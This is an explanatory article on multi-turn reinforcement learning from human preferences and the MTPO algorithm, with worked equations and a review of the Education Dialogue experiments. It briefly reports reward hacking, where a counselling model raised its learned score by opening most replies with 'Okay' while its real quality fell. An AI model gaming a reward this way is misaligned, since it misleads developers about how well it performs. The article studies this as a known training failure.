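# Multi-turn reinforcement learning from human preferences for language models, and its limits in personalisation

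## What does it mean to train a language model on preferences between conversations?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text that people prefer. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and a chatbot is a language model that writes its side of a conversation one reply at a time. In the usual form of RLHF, people compare two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more probable. In multi-turn RLHF, people read two whole conversations and pick the better one, and the training procedure has to determine which replies made it better.

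The method is older than today's chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, with people choosing the best of four continuations or summaries. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) continued the work on summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the general range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Raters preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Shani, Rosenberg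 and colleagues (2024) extended the method to whole conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, which is the reference point here.

For mathematics and code, developers have since moved to rewards that a program can verify, for example by running unit tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that rewards learned from preferences remain valuable for open-ended tasks, where no such check exists. They give counselling as an example, and much ordinary conversation also lacks such a check.

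### From two replies to a trained model

Training starts from a model that already follows instructions fairly well, usually because it has learned from demonstrations that people wrote. The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply. A frozen copy of the starting model is the *reference policy*.

The policy writes two replies, y and y', to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. Raters compare replies instead of scoring each one because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found. Projects often show raters more than two replies at once. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine replies, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

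From many such choices the developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives a reply a numerical score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952:

P(y over y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y')), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores y at 2.0 and y' at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts about an 82 per cent chance that a rater prefers y. Equal scores would give 50 per cent. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only their difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

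Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater picked y and 1.70 if they picked y', so a surprising choice moves the scores much more than an expected one. If raters split evenly over a pair, the two replies' scores move towards each other, whether the raters were careless or wanted different things.

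In the last step, the policy writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The reward model learned only from the kinds of replies that raters compared, so its scores may be unreliable for other text. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty* from the score, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. If training has made a reply eight times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is about 2.08. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 0.42, which reduces a score of 2.0 to 1.58. The penalty keeps the policy close to text for which the scores are meaningful and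 preserves some variety and coherence.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy exploits weaknesses in a reward model, raising its score without improving its replies. Baldo and colleagues give a recent example. They trained a counselling model on scores derived from psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. The reward model's score kept rising, while the result on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37.

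### One decision or many

In the procedure above, the policy makes one decision. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The policy receives a prompt, writes a reply and gets a reward, and the episode ends. Even if the prompt contains ten earlier turns of dialogue, this is still a one-step problem, because the policy writes a single reply and nothing the user does afterwards affects training.

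Shani and colleagues model a conversation as a *contextual Markov decision process*, a standard formal description of acting in stages under uncertainty. Its parts map onto a dialogue as follows.

- The context is what holds for the whole conversation, such as the opening prompt.
- The state at step h is the dialogue up to that point.
- The action is the model's next reply, a whole message.
- The transition is the user's answer. The new state is the old dialogue with the reply and the answer added to it.
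- After H steps the conversation stops, and only then does a judgement arrive. It compares the final states of two conversations that began from the same context.

The one-step version is the special case H = 1. The longer version adds a transition between turns, in which the user answers the model's reply. The model can influence that answer but does not write it, so the same reply may lead to different conversations. The model also has to continue from the dialogue its earlier replies produced, even if those replies were bad.

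The Bradley–Terry formula carries over with little change. Now r scores a finished conversation, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a judge prefers one conversation to the other. Christiano and colleagues had already used the formula this way, scoring a clip by summing the rewards at each moment in it. The KL penalty also carries over and is summed over the turns. Multi-turn RLHF in the narrow sense trains a policy to maximise the learned conversation score. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the main algorithm of Shani and colleagues, uses the predicted preferences directly instead of a score.

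### What the rater gets to see

Suppose a user asks a language model when the football season starts. Half the people who ask this mean American football and half mean soccer. The model can immediately give the date for the American season, or it can ask which sport the user means.

*Turn-level feedback* is a judgement on that one reply. The rater compares two candidates, one that looks finished and helpful and one that has not yet told the user anything. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that raters tend to prefer complete but presumptuous answers, and that this is why assistants so often guess. Shani and colleagues similarly point out that it is very hard to know which choice was better without seeing the user's reaction and the model's next reply to it.

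*Conversation-level feedback* is given after the conversation ends. By then, the direct answer has satisfied half of the users, while the others have had to correct the model or have left with the wrong date. If the model instead asks a question and uses the reply correctly, every user it asked gets the right date after one more exchange. The ranking of the two first replies can therefore reverse, even though the replies themselves are the same.

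Zhang and colleagues label replies using almost exactly this calculation. For each first reply, either a direct answer or a question, they simulate several users with different intentions, let the conversation run through one clarification, and count the share of users who get the answer they wanted. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model gains nothing by asking about an unambiguous request. The label still applies to a single reply, but it is now based on what that reply led to. This suggests that the problem with turn-level feedback is mostly that it is given before the rest of the conversation is known.

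Their experiments, on short factual questions, give the idea limited support. Models that learned to ask questions from these labels were compared with models that learned from a ready-made reward model trained on single-turn preferences. On three base models, the first group scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 on F1, against 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 for the second. F1 combines how many of a model's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found. But the ready-made reward model was trained on different data, so the gap may not be due to the extra turn alone. The simulated users were also programs that had been given the wanted answer.

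Deciding when to ask a clarifying question proved harder than asking a good one. A version based on Llama 2 that could choose between answering and asking agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for random choice. It did better at recognising unambiguous questions that it could already answer correctly (61.9 per cent against 55.4).

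### The price of waiting for the end

If a conversation has ten model replies, turn-level feedback gives a separate judgement of each reply, while conversation-level feedback gives one judgement for all ten. The problem of working out which replies were responsible for that one judgement is called *credit assignment*.

Suppose the model asks which football the user means, learns that it is the American game, and then gives last year's date. In a second conversation, the model guesses the American game, happens to be right, and gives the correct date. A sensible judge would fairly prefer the second conversation, but that preference counts against a good question. The value of asking becomes clear only over many conversations, as guesses go wrong and questions lead to correct answers. Variation in users' answers makes that value harder to detect.

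The simplest method gives every reply in a conversation the same share of the credit. Baldo and colleagues did this in a multi-turn run with a simulated patient and up to four counsellor replies. They computed one number for the whole conversation, relative to others from the same starting point, and applied it to every word the model had written. The benchmark result again rose and then fell while the reward climbed. Their reward was an average of scores for single replies, so the run shows that training over several turns does not by itself prevent reward hacking, but it did not test a reward based on a judgement of the whole conversation. Shani and colleagues instead estimate, for each reply at each point, how the final comparison is likely to turn out if the conversation continues from there.

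Preferences between whole conversations are also harder to collect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that the widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of conversations that differ only in the last turn, because comparing two long dialogues takes raters far more time. They instead generated pairs of conversations with a language model that played both user and assistant for up to five turns. In one conversation of each pair, the model received hidden instructions to reply worse. These pairs are easy to produce, but the researchers created the difference in quality themselves, and it may not resemble what separates a good conversation from a poor one for a real user.

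### Three things that "personalisation" can mean

Personalisation means fitting the conversation to the preferences or needs of the particular person in it. Discussions of it tend to conflate three abilities that a system can have separately.

The first is remembering a preference that the user has stated. If someone wrote last week that "football" always means the American game, the system has to store the remark and apply it when the word comes up again. This requires memory and following an instruction, but no insight into the user.

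A model can infer preferences that the user hasn't stated. If the user asked about touchdowns ten minutes earlier, "football" probably means American football. The model can also use evidence from outside the conversation. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns unstated preferences from each user's earlier choices between pairs of replies. For a user with no such record and no written description, the system uses a generic profile. Inference saves the user effort, but it can be wrong without anyone noticing.

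Asking a question takes up one of the user's turns and yields nothing until the user answers and the model uses the answer. Of the three, asking depends most directly on conversation-level feedback, since a rater who sees only the question cannot see its benefit. It also doesn't guarantee either of the others. A model may ask a good question, use the answer once and lose it by the next day, or it may ask for something it could have inferred from the previous message.

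A judgement at the end of a conversation can reward all three, provided that the judge can tell whether the conversation suited the user. That condition is hard to meet. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that their raters were not the users who wrote the prompts, and could misread what those users meant. Someone who compares two finished conversations has more evidence, because they can read the user's replies, but is usually still a third party.

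## How does Multi-turn Preference Optimization work?

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) turns one judgement at the end of a conversation into a training signal for every reply in it. The policy generates conversations, a preference model compares each one with another from the same policy, and training raises the probability of replies that tend to lead to preferred conversations. Shani and colleagues built MTPO on Nash-MD, a single-turn algorithm that Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

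### Comparing two finished conversations

The preference model takes an opening prompt and two finished conversations that began from it, x and x'. It outputs P(x over x'), the probability that a judge prefers x. The probabilities for the two conversations add up to one, so if x has a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, x' has a 30 per cent chance.

The two conversations share a prompt but not the user's later answers, so one may be preferred partly because its user was easier to help. The preference model also has no input that identifies the user, so it can only use information about the user that appears in the text.

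Munos and colleagues object to using a reward model here partly because scores put all conversations in a single order. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must also score higher than C. A preference model can also represent a cycle, in which C is preferred to A. Cycles may arise when the judges are different people, even if each of them is consistent.

Their other objection is that scores depend on which policy supplied the training data. A conversation's score implicitly compares it with the other conversations in the data. If the judges do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting scores change when a different policy supplies the conversations, whereas the probability that a random judge prefers x to x' stays the same whichever policy wrote them. This argument assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Munos and colleagues accept that a preference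 model fitted to limited data will still be less accurate for kinds of text that are rare in that data.

### A policy that no other policy beats

A preference model cannot say how good a conversation is on its own, so "maximise the score" is no longer available as an aim. What one can define is the chance that one policy beats another. Let both policies hold a conversation from the same prompt. P(π over π') is the probability that the judge prefers the conversation by π, averaged over prompts, replies and users' answers. The aim is then

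π* = argmax over π of [ min over π' of P(π over π') ].

For each candidate π, the inner part finds the opponent that does best against it. The outer part then picks the candidate that does best against its strongest opponent.

The formula describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and one player's gain is the other's loss. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching alone. Because the rules are the same for both players, the game has an equilibrium in which both choose the same policy. This policy wins at least half the time against any other.

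Suppose a tutoring model can lecture, hold a discussion or set an exercise. Judges prefer lectures to discussions 70 per cent of the time, discussions to exercises 70 per cent of the time, and exercises to lectures 70 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to an equal number of comparisons of each kind are the same for all three styles. A model that maximises the score may therefore lecture every time, even though a model that always sets exercises would beat it 70 per cent of the time. The equilibrium policy picks each style with probability one third and wins half the time against any opponent, but it does not match the style to the student.

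*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces the solution to work from the 1960s onwards, which called it the "minimax winner", and to later work, which called it the "von Neumann winner". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying it as an aim for learning from human comparisons, and Munos and colleagues with later adding a penalty for straying from a reference policy.

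### The price of straying from the reference policy

MTPO keeps that penalty and applies it to whole conversations. Write μ for the reference policy. The *regularised preference* is

P_α(π over π') = P(π over π') − α · KL(π‖μ) + α · KL(π'‖μ).

The number α sets how heavily a player is penalised for moving away from μ, as β did in the single-turn method. Each player's score falls with its own distance from μ and rises with its opponent's. Suppose π beats π' 60 per cent of the time, but its distance from μ is 3 and that of π' is 1. With α at 0.01, the regularised preference is 0.60 − 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.58, so π still wins. With α at 0.1, it is 0.60 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and π loses. Because each player gains what its opponent is penalised, the two scores still add up to one. Shani and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium.

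The KL terms here compare probabilities of entire conversations, including the parts that the user writes. At first sight that would require a model of how users answer. It doesn't, because the probability of a conversation is a product: the probability of the model's first reply, times that of the user's answer, times that of the next reply, and so on. When one divides the product for π by the product for μ, the user's factors are the same in both and cancel. The logarithm then turns the remaining product into a sum:

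KL(π‖μ) = average, over conversations held by π, of Σ_h KL(π‖μ)[x_h],

where x_h is the dialogue up to turn h and KL(π‖μ)[x_h] compares the two policies' probabilities for the next reply. If π is twice as likely as μ to give the first reply and one and a half times as likely to give the second, the conversation is three times as likely under π. The logarithms are 0.69 and 0.41, and they add up to 1.10, the logarithm of 3. The algorithm can therefore charge the penalty turn by turn.

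### What a single reply is worth

The judgement can't be divided in this way, because it arrives only once. To pass it back to earlier turns, MTPO uses a *Q-function*, the standard tool in reinforcement learning for valuing an action by what it leads to. For a reply y in the dialogue x_h,

Q(x_h, y) = average of [ P(final conversation over π') − α · Σ KL(π‖μ) from turn h to the end ].

If the model gives reply y and π writes all its later replies, Q is the chance that the finished conversation beats one held by π', minus the penalties from turn h onwards. Q is averaged over everything the user might answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. For the football question in the previous section, the average includes both users who mean American football and users who mean soccer, in the proportions that the dialogue so far makes likely.

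This Q-function depends on two policies instead of the usual one, because a preference always needs something to compare with. The policy π continues from the current dialogue, while the comparison policy π' starts again from the opening prompt. Shani and colleagues explain that π' starts again because a good policy should be preferred to every alternative, including those that would never have arrived at the current dialogue.

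Starting the comparison from the opening prompt is also necessary for credit assignment. Suppose the model's first reply gave the date for the wrong sport, and the user is now annoyed. If the comparison policy started from this point, it would face the same annoyed user. In training, MTPO uses the current policy for both π and π', so each side would win half the time, whether the first reply had gone well or badly. Leaving the penalties aside, every dialogue would be worth 0.5, and training would have no signal that the first reply was a mistake. If the comparison starts from the opening prompt, the bad dialogue might be worth 0.3 and the good one 0.6, and MTPO can attribute this difference to the first reply.

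Shani and colleagues then prove, in a *value difference lemma*, that the difference between two policies' performance against a common opponent equals a sum of per-turn differences that depend only on the Q-values and the KL terms. Improving the choice of reply separately at each point in a dialogue therefore improves the policy as a whole, even though the preference model only compares complete conversations.

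### One update by hand

MTPO begins with π equal to μ and repeats one step. In each possible dialogue, it looks for reply probabilities that give high Q-values while staying close to both the reference policy and the current policy. This is a form of *mirror descent*, an optimisation method that charges for the distance moved at each step. Since the opponent is the current policy itself, the method is also a form of *self-play*, like that of chess programs that learn from games against themselves. The problem has an explicit solution:

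π_new(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1−αη) · exp(η · Q(x, y)).

The sign ∝ means that we then divide the results by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. The number η is the learning rate, or step size. The first two factors form a weighted average of the old probabilities on a logarithmic scale, and the third raises the probability of replies with a high Q. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) has the same formula for the single-turn case, where Q is the chance that a reply beats one from the current policy.

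Suppose a user who has been setting up a sports calendar asks in their second message when the football season starts. The model can ask which sport they mean or answer at once. Both μ and π assign probability 0.2 to asking. Asking has a Q of 0.7 and answering 0.4. Let α be 0.1 and η be 1, so αη is 0.1.

| Reply | μ^0.1 · π^0.9 | exp(Q) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.200 | 2.014 | 0.403 | 0.252 |
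| Answer | 0.800 | 1.492 | 1.193 | 0.748 |

The probability of asking rises from 0.20 to about 0.25. This change depends only on the gap of 0.3 between the two Q-values, since adding the same amount to both would cancel in the division. The current policy's average Q here is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46, slightly under one half, so conversations that reach this point do a little worse than the policy's typical conversation from the same prompt.

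If Q stayed fixed, a second update would take the probability of asking to about 0.31. It would reach 0.64 after ten updates and 0.78 after twenty, and it would settle at about 0.83. The resting point comes from setting the new policy equal to the old one, which gives

π*(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp(Q(x, y) / α).

The initial odds of asking are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With α at 0.1, the formula multiplies them by exp(0.3 / 0.1), about 20, which raises the odds to 5.02 and the probability to 0.83. With α at 0.3, the same difference in Q would raise the probability of asking only to 0.40. With α at 0.01, the multiplier would be exp(30), and the model would almost always ask. Shani and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0025 to 0.1 and settled on 0.01 or less, so modest differences in Q could produce nearly deterministic behaviour.

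If μ gives a reply zero probability, the reply stays at zero however good it is, because the update only multiplies probabilities. A neural language model rarely gives a reply exactly zero probability, but a reply it almost never produces will hardly ever appear in training. A reference policy that almost never asks questions is therefore a poor starting point for learning to ask them.

Q also changes during training. The value of asking rises as the model learns to use the answers, and the opponent improves as well. In the tutoring example, exercises beat lectures, so exercises gain value when the policy drifts towards lectures. Once the policy has moved towards exercises, discussions gain value. Self-play without a penalty can cycle like this without settling, but here the steady pull towards μ stops it.

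### What the theorem guarantees

Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO approaches the equilibrium of the regularised game. With a learning rate that shrinks as η_t = 2 / (α(t+2)), the distance after t updates obeys

KL(π*‖π_t) ≤ 32 · H · B² / (α² · (t+1)).

H is the number of turns and B is a bound on the size of the Q-values. The error bound falls as 1/t, so doubling the number of updates halves it. The hand-worked step with η = 1 and α = 0.1 corresponds to t = 18 in this schedule.

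The proof tracks the distance to the equilibrium after each update. An update multiplies that distance by (1 − αη), which shrinks it, and adds an error proportional to η². Another term compares the current policy's score against itself with the equilibrium policy's score against the current policy. The first score is exactly one half and the second is at least one half, so this term never increases the distance. The steps start large to reduce the distance quickly, then get smaller to limit the added errors.

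The convergence guarantee applies to the latest policy. Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium. For a language model, using this average would mean storing many large networks and sampling from all of them.

The bound is of little use for predicting training time. With ten turns, α = 0.01 and B = 1, the smallest value the theorem allows, the right-hand side is 3.2 million divided by t+1. After 50,000 updates, the number of training steps in the experiments, it is still 64, which allows a policy very different from the equilibrium. B can also be much larger than 1, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any reply. That probability is tiny when replies are whole messages. Training may go much faster than this worst-case bound.

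Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) claim a faster rate in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*. They measure error as ε, the most that any opponent could gain against the policy. By their count, the algorithm of Shani and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε² updates, while their own, OMPO, needs on the order of 1/ε. (The 1/ε² figure fits the theorem above, because a KL distance of k can shift a win probability by at most √(k/2), so halving the shift takes about four times as many updates.) OMPO adds a guess about how the opponent will change, by counting the latest comparison twice and subtracting the one before. On ten small artificial worlds with exact Q-values, it came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while a version without the guess needed 2,000. The two guarantees differ, however, because OMPO assumes a judgement at every turn, and its theorem covers an average over all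 updates, while MTPO's covers the latest policy.

The MTPO theorem makes two demanding assumptions: that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every reply in every possible dialogue, and that the algorithm has the exact Q-values. In the abstract on Google's research site, the researchers describe this as the setting in which the transition model (how users respond) and the preference model (how judges choose) are known. The theorem guarantees convergence to an equilibrium under the preference model, so if that model is wrong about what people want, the resulting policy will fit the model's errors.

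### From a table to a neural network

There are too many possible dialogues to list in a table, so Shani and colleagues trained two neural networks in an arrangement called *actor-critic*. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V, the average Q over the replies the policy might give. V is a forecast of how the finished conversation will compare with others.

1. The algorithm draws a batch of opening prompts.
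2. The current policy holds two conversations from each prompt, with another language model in the role of the user.
3. A preference model, which the researchers trained beforehand on stored comparisons, reads both conversations and outputs the probability that one is better.
4. The algorithm estimates the *advantage* of each reply, A = Q − V, which measures how much better the reply was than the policy's average in that dialogue.
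5. The actor makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, subject to the KL penalty. The critic adjusts its forecasts towards what happened.

In the football example, V is 0.46, so asking has an advantage of 0.24 and answering has an advantage of −0.06. The actor's loss is −A · log π(y | x) + α · KL(π‖μ)[x], and the critic's loss is its squared forecasting error.

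The algorithm has to estimate the advantage from single conversations, so it uses *generalised advantage estimation*, a standard technique that blends the critic's forecasts with the final result. Suppose the critic's forecast is 0.46 before the model asks its question and 0.65 once the user has answered. After the next exchange it drops to 0.60, and the preference model finally gives the conversation 0.80. The changes are +0.19, −0.05 and +0.20. Each reply gets credit for the change directly after it, plus the later changes at a discount. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Shani and colleagues used, and leaving out the KL penalties, the question gets 0.19 − 0.0475 + 0.1805, or about 0.32. The second reply gets 0.14 and the last gets 0.20. This is finer-grained than giving all replies the same credit, but a critic that cannot distinguish promising dialogues from hopeless ones adds mostly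 noise. In the experiments, policy learning began only after 1,000 steps, which presumably gave the critic time to become useful.

The critic makes one forecast per turn, whereas earlier work on summaries made one per token (the word or word fragment a language model writes at each step). Forecasting once per turn fits the theory, which treats a whole reply as one action. Shani and colleagues leave combinations of the two approaches for later research.

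The neural version also omits part of the update. In the exact rule, a second KL term, with weight 1 − αη, penalises distance from the current policy. Shani and colleagues dropped it for simplicity and speed, and kept only the penalty for distance from the reference policy. They argue that the fixed reference already stabilises training, but they expect the missing term would help, and they did not test this. The theorem doesn't cover the system they trained, because that system omits this term, replaces exact Q-values with sampled estimates, and uses a network instead of a table. A change to the network that improves one dialogue may make others worse, which cannot happen in a table.

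Some later theory comes closer to neural networks. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, when the policy depends on adjustable parameters, its latest version converges with high probability. The proof is for a related method called Online IPO and covers judgements of single replies.

### MTPO-τ and its debt to Nash-MD

Self-play has a practical weakness. If the policy nearly always gives the same replies, its two conversations from one prompt will be almost identical, and a comparison between them teaches it almost nothing. MTPO-τ is a variant that plays with a blend of the current policy and the reference policy:

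π_mix(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1−αη) · μ(y | x)^(αη).

If the current policy asks a question with probability 0.8, the reference policy does so with probability 0.2, and αη is 0.1, the blend asks with probability 0.75. The update then multiplies π_mix by exp(ηQ), as before. The MTPO update already contained this blend, as the product of its first two factors. Only Q changes, and it now measures how the blend performs against itself.

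The blend comes from Nash-MD, where it serves as the opponent. In the single-turn setting, it gives Nash-MD a guarantee that does not depend on μ_min, an advantage Munos and colleagues stress in their comparison with MTPO. The general multi-turn bound for MTPO-τ depends on μ_min because Q also includes penalties for later turns, which can be large if the reference policy assigns some replies very low probability.

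Munos and colleagues tested different amounts of blending on summaries, with a large language model as judge. With a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy, the model beat pure self-play 59 per cent of the time, but with a weight of 0.25 it tied. Training only against the fixed starting model did far worse, beating self-play only 21 per cent of the time. Some blending may help, but how much depends on the case. Munos and colleagues did not tune their settings fully and present the tests as an illustration.

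The theory for MTPO-τ ties the amount of blending to the learning rate, so it shrinks as training goes on. In the experiments, Shani and colleagues treated it as a separate setting, τ, and chose 0.0375 from four candidates, one of which was zero. MTPO-τ did somewhat better than plain MTPO in their tests. They conjecture that the blend produced more varied conversations and hence more informative comparisons. Blending requires keeping the reference policy available while generating text. An exact blend would also require a sum over all possible replies, which Munos and colleagues approximated by averaging the two models' raw outputs, the numbers used to compute next-token probabilities.

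### Multi-turn RLHF: a fixed score in place of an opponent

The same machinery works with a reward model. In multi-turn RLHF, the Q-function becomes

Q(x_h, y) = average of [ r(final conversation) − α · Σ KL(π‖μ) from turn h to the end ],

where r is the learned conversation score. Everything else stays the same, including the update rule, the critic and the penalty. Shani and colleagues prove that this version also converges at a rate of 1/t, to the policy with the highest score after penalties. Because they differ in so little, the two algorithms make a fair test of whether learning from preferences directly is worth the trouble.

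A reward model is fixed before training starts, so its scores reflect the conversations that the developers had collected by then. As the policy improves, nearly all its conversations may score well by that standard. MTPO instead compares each new conversation with those the current policy produces, so the standard rises as the policy improves. However, MTPO's preference model is also fixed, and both models may be wrong about conversations unlike those in their training data.

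The two versions can also disagree when the judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as Munos and colleagues point out for single replies. In a conversation, differences in how users respond are enough to cause this. Suppose a bold opening leads to a conversation that scores 10 for four users in ten and −2 for the other six, while a cautious opening leads to a score of 1 for everyone. The bold opening has the higher average, 2.8 against 1, so multi-turn RLHF favours it. But a judge who compares one conversation of each kind will prefer the cautious one about 57 per cent of the time, because each comparison counts as one win, however high the winning score. With a small enough penalty, MTPO would learn the cautious opening.

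## What did the 2024 experiments show, and what was the model rewarded for?

Shani and colleagues built *Education Dialogue* to test their algorithms on conversations with no explicit score. It is a collection of simulated lessons in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. The model being trained played the teacher and did not know at the start how the student preferred to learn. A smaller test, Car Dealer, used the price of the car as its score. Language models played every part and did all the judging in both tests.

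### How the lessons came about

Shani and colleagues had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write the original lessons. It wrote both sides of each lesson at once to keep them consistent. Each prompt named a topic, such as photosynthesis or the Cold War, and gave the student one of four preferred ways of learning: discussion and questions, lectures, hands-on activities, or stories and games. The prompt also specified how the student reacts to any other kind of teaching. Some students get rude, disengaged, frustrated or anxious, while others may adapt or tell the teacher what they would prefer.

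The simulated teachers also had favourite methods, and most of them were inflexible. In only one of the five possible reactions to a different method might the teacher adapt to the student. In the others, the teacher would get frustrated, blame the student, give up, or perhaps insist on their own method. The prompt also gave the teacher only a small chance of getting the student to understand. Much of the resulting data therefore shows bad teaching.

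The researchers then trained two much smaller models to imitate these lessons, one as the teacher and one as the student. Both were T5 models, an older Google family, in versions with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. This imitation step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), and the teacher it produces is the weakest baseline in the experiments. In one lesson the small models generated, the student asks to discuss the periodic table, and the teacher answers that class discussions are a waste of time.

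Next, the small models held pairs of lessons, and Gemini Ultra picked the better one in each pair. The researchers used these choices to train both the reward model for multi-turn RLHF and the preference model for MTPO. Apart from what they learned by imitation, the two algorithms learned about good teaching only from Gemini's answers to one prompt.

### Labels for single replies

The main hypothesis was that feedback on whole conversations trains a better policy than feedback on single replies. To test this, the researchers generated two teacher replies at each turn of a lesson and labelled each pair in two ways.

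For the *single-turn-reward* labels, Gemini read the dialogue so far and two candidate replies, then predicted which reply would lead to the better interaction. Shani and colleagues note that projects with human raters commonly evaluate multi-turn data this way. For the *single-turn-value* labels, the lesson continued from each reply to its end, and Gemini compared the finished lessons to choose the reply that led to the better one. Zhang and colleagues' labels for clarifying questions, described earlier, are based on the same idea.

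The researchers trained two policies on each set of labels, one with ordinary RLHF and one with Nash-MD, the single-turn algorithm that MTPO builds on. This gave four single-turn baselines.

### Win rates under two judges

A judge compares two trained teachers by reading a lesson from each and picking the better one. Gemini Ultra judged the most promising candidates, with 1,000 conversations per comparison. "Single-turn RLHF" in the table is the version trained on single-turn-reward labels.

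| Winner and opponent | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ over SFT | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| MTPO-τ over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over SFT | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| Single-turn RLHF over SFT | 79.4% | 70.5% |

(The 95.1 per cent may be slightly off. The original table gives the reverse comparison as 6.9 per cent, and the two should add up to 100.)

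MTPO-τ won clearly at both sizes. Its lead over SFT is the least informative of these results because the SFT teacher was trained on lessons in which teachers blame students and give up, so a policy could win many of those comparisons just by responding pleasantly.

The evidence for conversation-level feedback itself comes from comparing multi-turn with single-turn RLHF, since both maximise a learned score. At 770 million parameters, the multi-turn version won only 54.8 per cent of comparisons. Sampling error on 1,000 comparisons is about three percentage points either way, and training runs can differ by more than that. At 3 billion parameters, it won 82 per cent. The advantage may grow with model size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

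For the full set of comparisons, the researchers used a judge that takes less compute, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 XL, and report that its choices correlate with Gemini's. They trained each method three times and averaged the results over all pairings of the runs. Against the four single-turn baselines, MTPO-τ won between 63.4 and 75.8 per cent of the time, plain MTPO between 60.4 and 71.9 per cent, and multi-turn RLHF between 55.0 and 67.2 per cent. MTPO-τ also beat multi-turn RLHF 58.8 per cent of the time and plain MTPO 56.1 per cent. MTPO-τ came first under both judges, but its lead over multi-turn RLHF was much smaller under Flan-T5 than under Gemini.

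Shani and colleagues conclude that all the multi-turn algorithms significantly outperform the single-turn ones. The evidence is strong for the MTPO variants but weaker for multi-turn RLHF, because its win rate of 55.0 per cent against Nash-MD with single-turn-value labels has a standard deviation of 7.3 points across runs. Its win rate against single-turn RLHF was 60.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 points.

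These win rates also don't fit a single scale of quality. Under Flan-T5, single-turn RLHF beat SFT 83.6 per cent of the time, and multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF 60.1 per cent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, multi-turn RLHF should then beat SFT about 88 per cent of the time. It did so only 78.8 per cent of the time, less often than single-turn RLHF did. A teacher's measured quality therefore depends partly on its opponent, which is the situation that preference models are meant to handle.

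### Knowing how the lesson ended did not help

Single-turn-value labels did not produce better teachers than single-turn-reward labels, even though they take the rest of the lesson into account. Under Flan-T5, RLHF with value labels won 48.5 per cent of its comparisons against RLHF with reward labels, and the figure for Nash-MD was 49 per cent. The work on clarifying questions suggested that turn-level feedback fails mostly because it comes too early, but waiting for the outcome was not enough to fix the problem in these lessons.

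One of two explanations Shani and colleagues offer is that a label based on the outcome depends on how the policy at that time continued the lesson, so it becomes misleading as training changes the policy. Suppose that asking students how they like to learn is useless at first because the teacher ignores the answers. A label from that period still counts against asking after the teacher has learned to use the answers. MTPO's critic, by contrast, keeps updating its forecasts as the policy changes.

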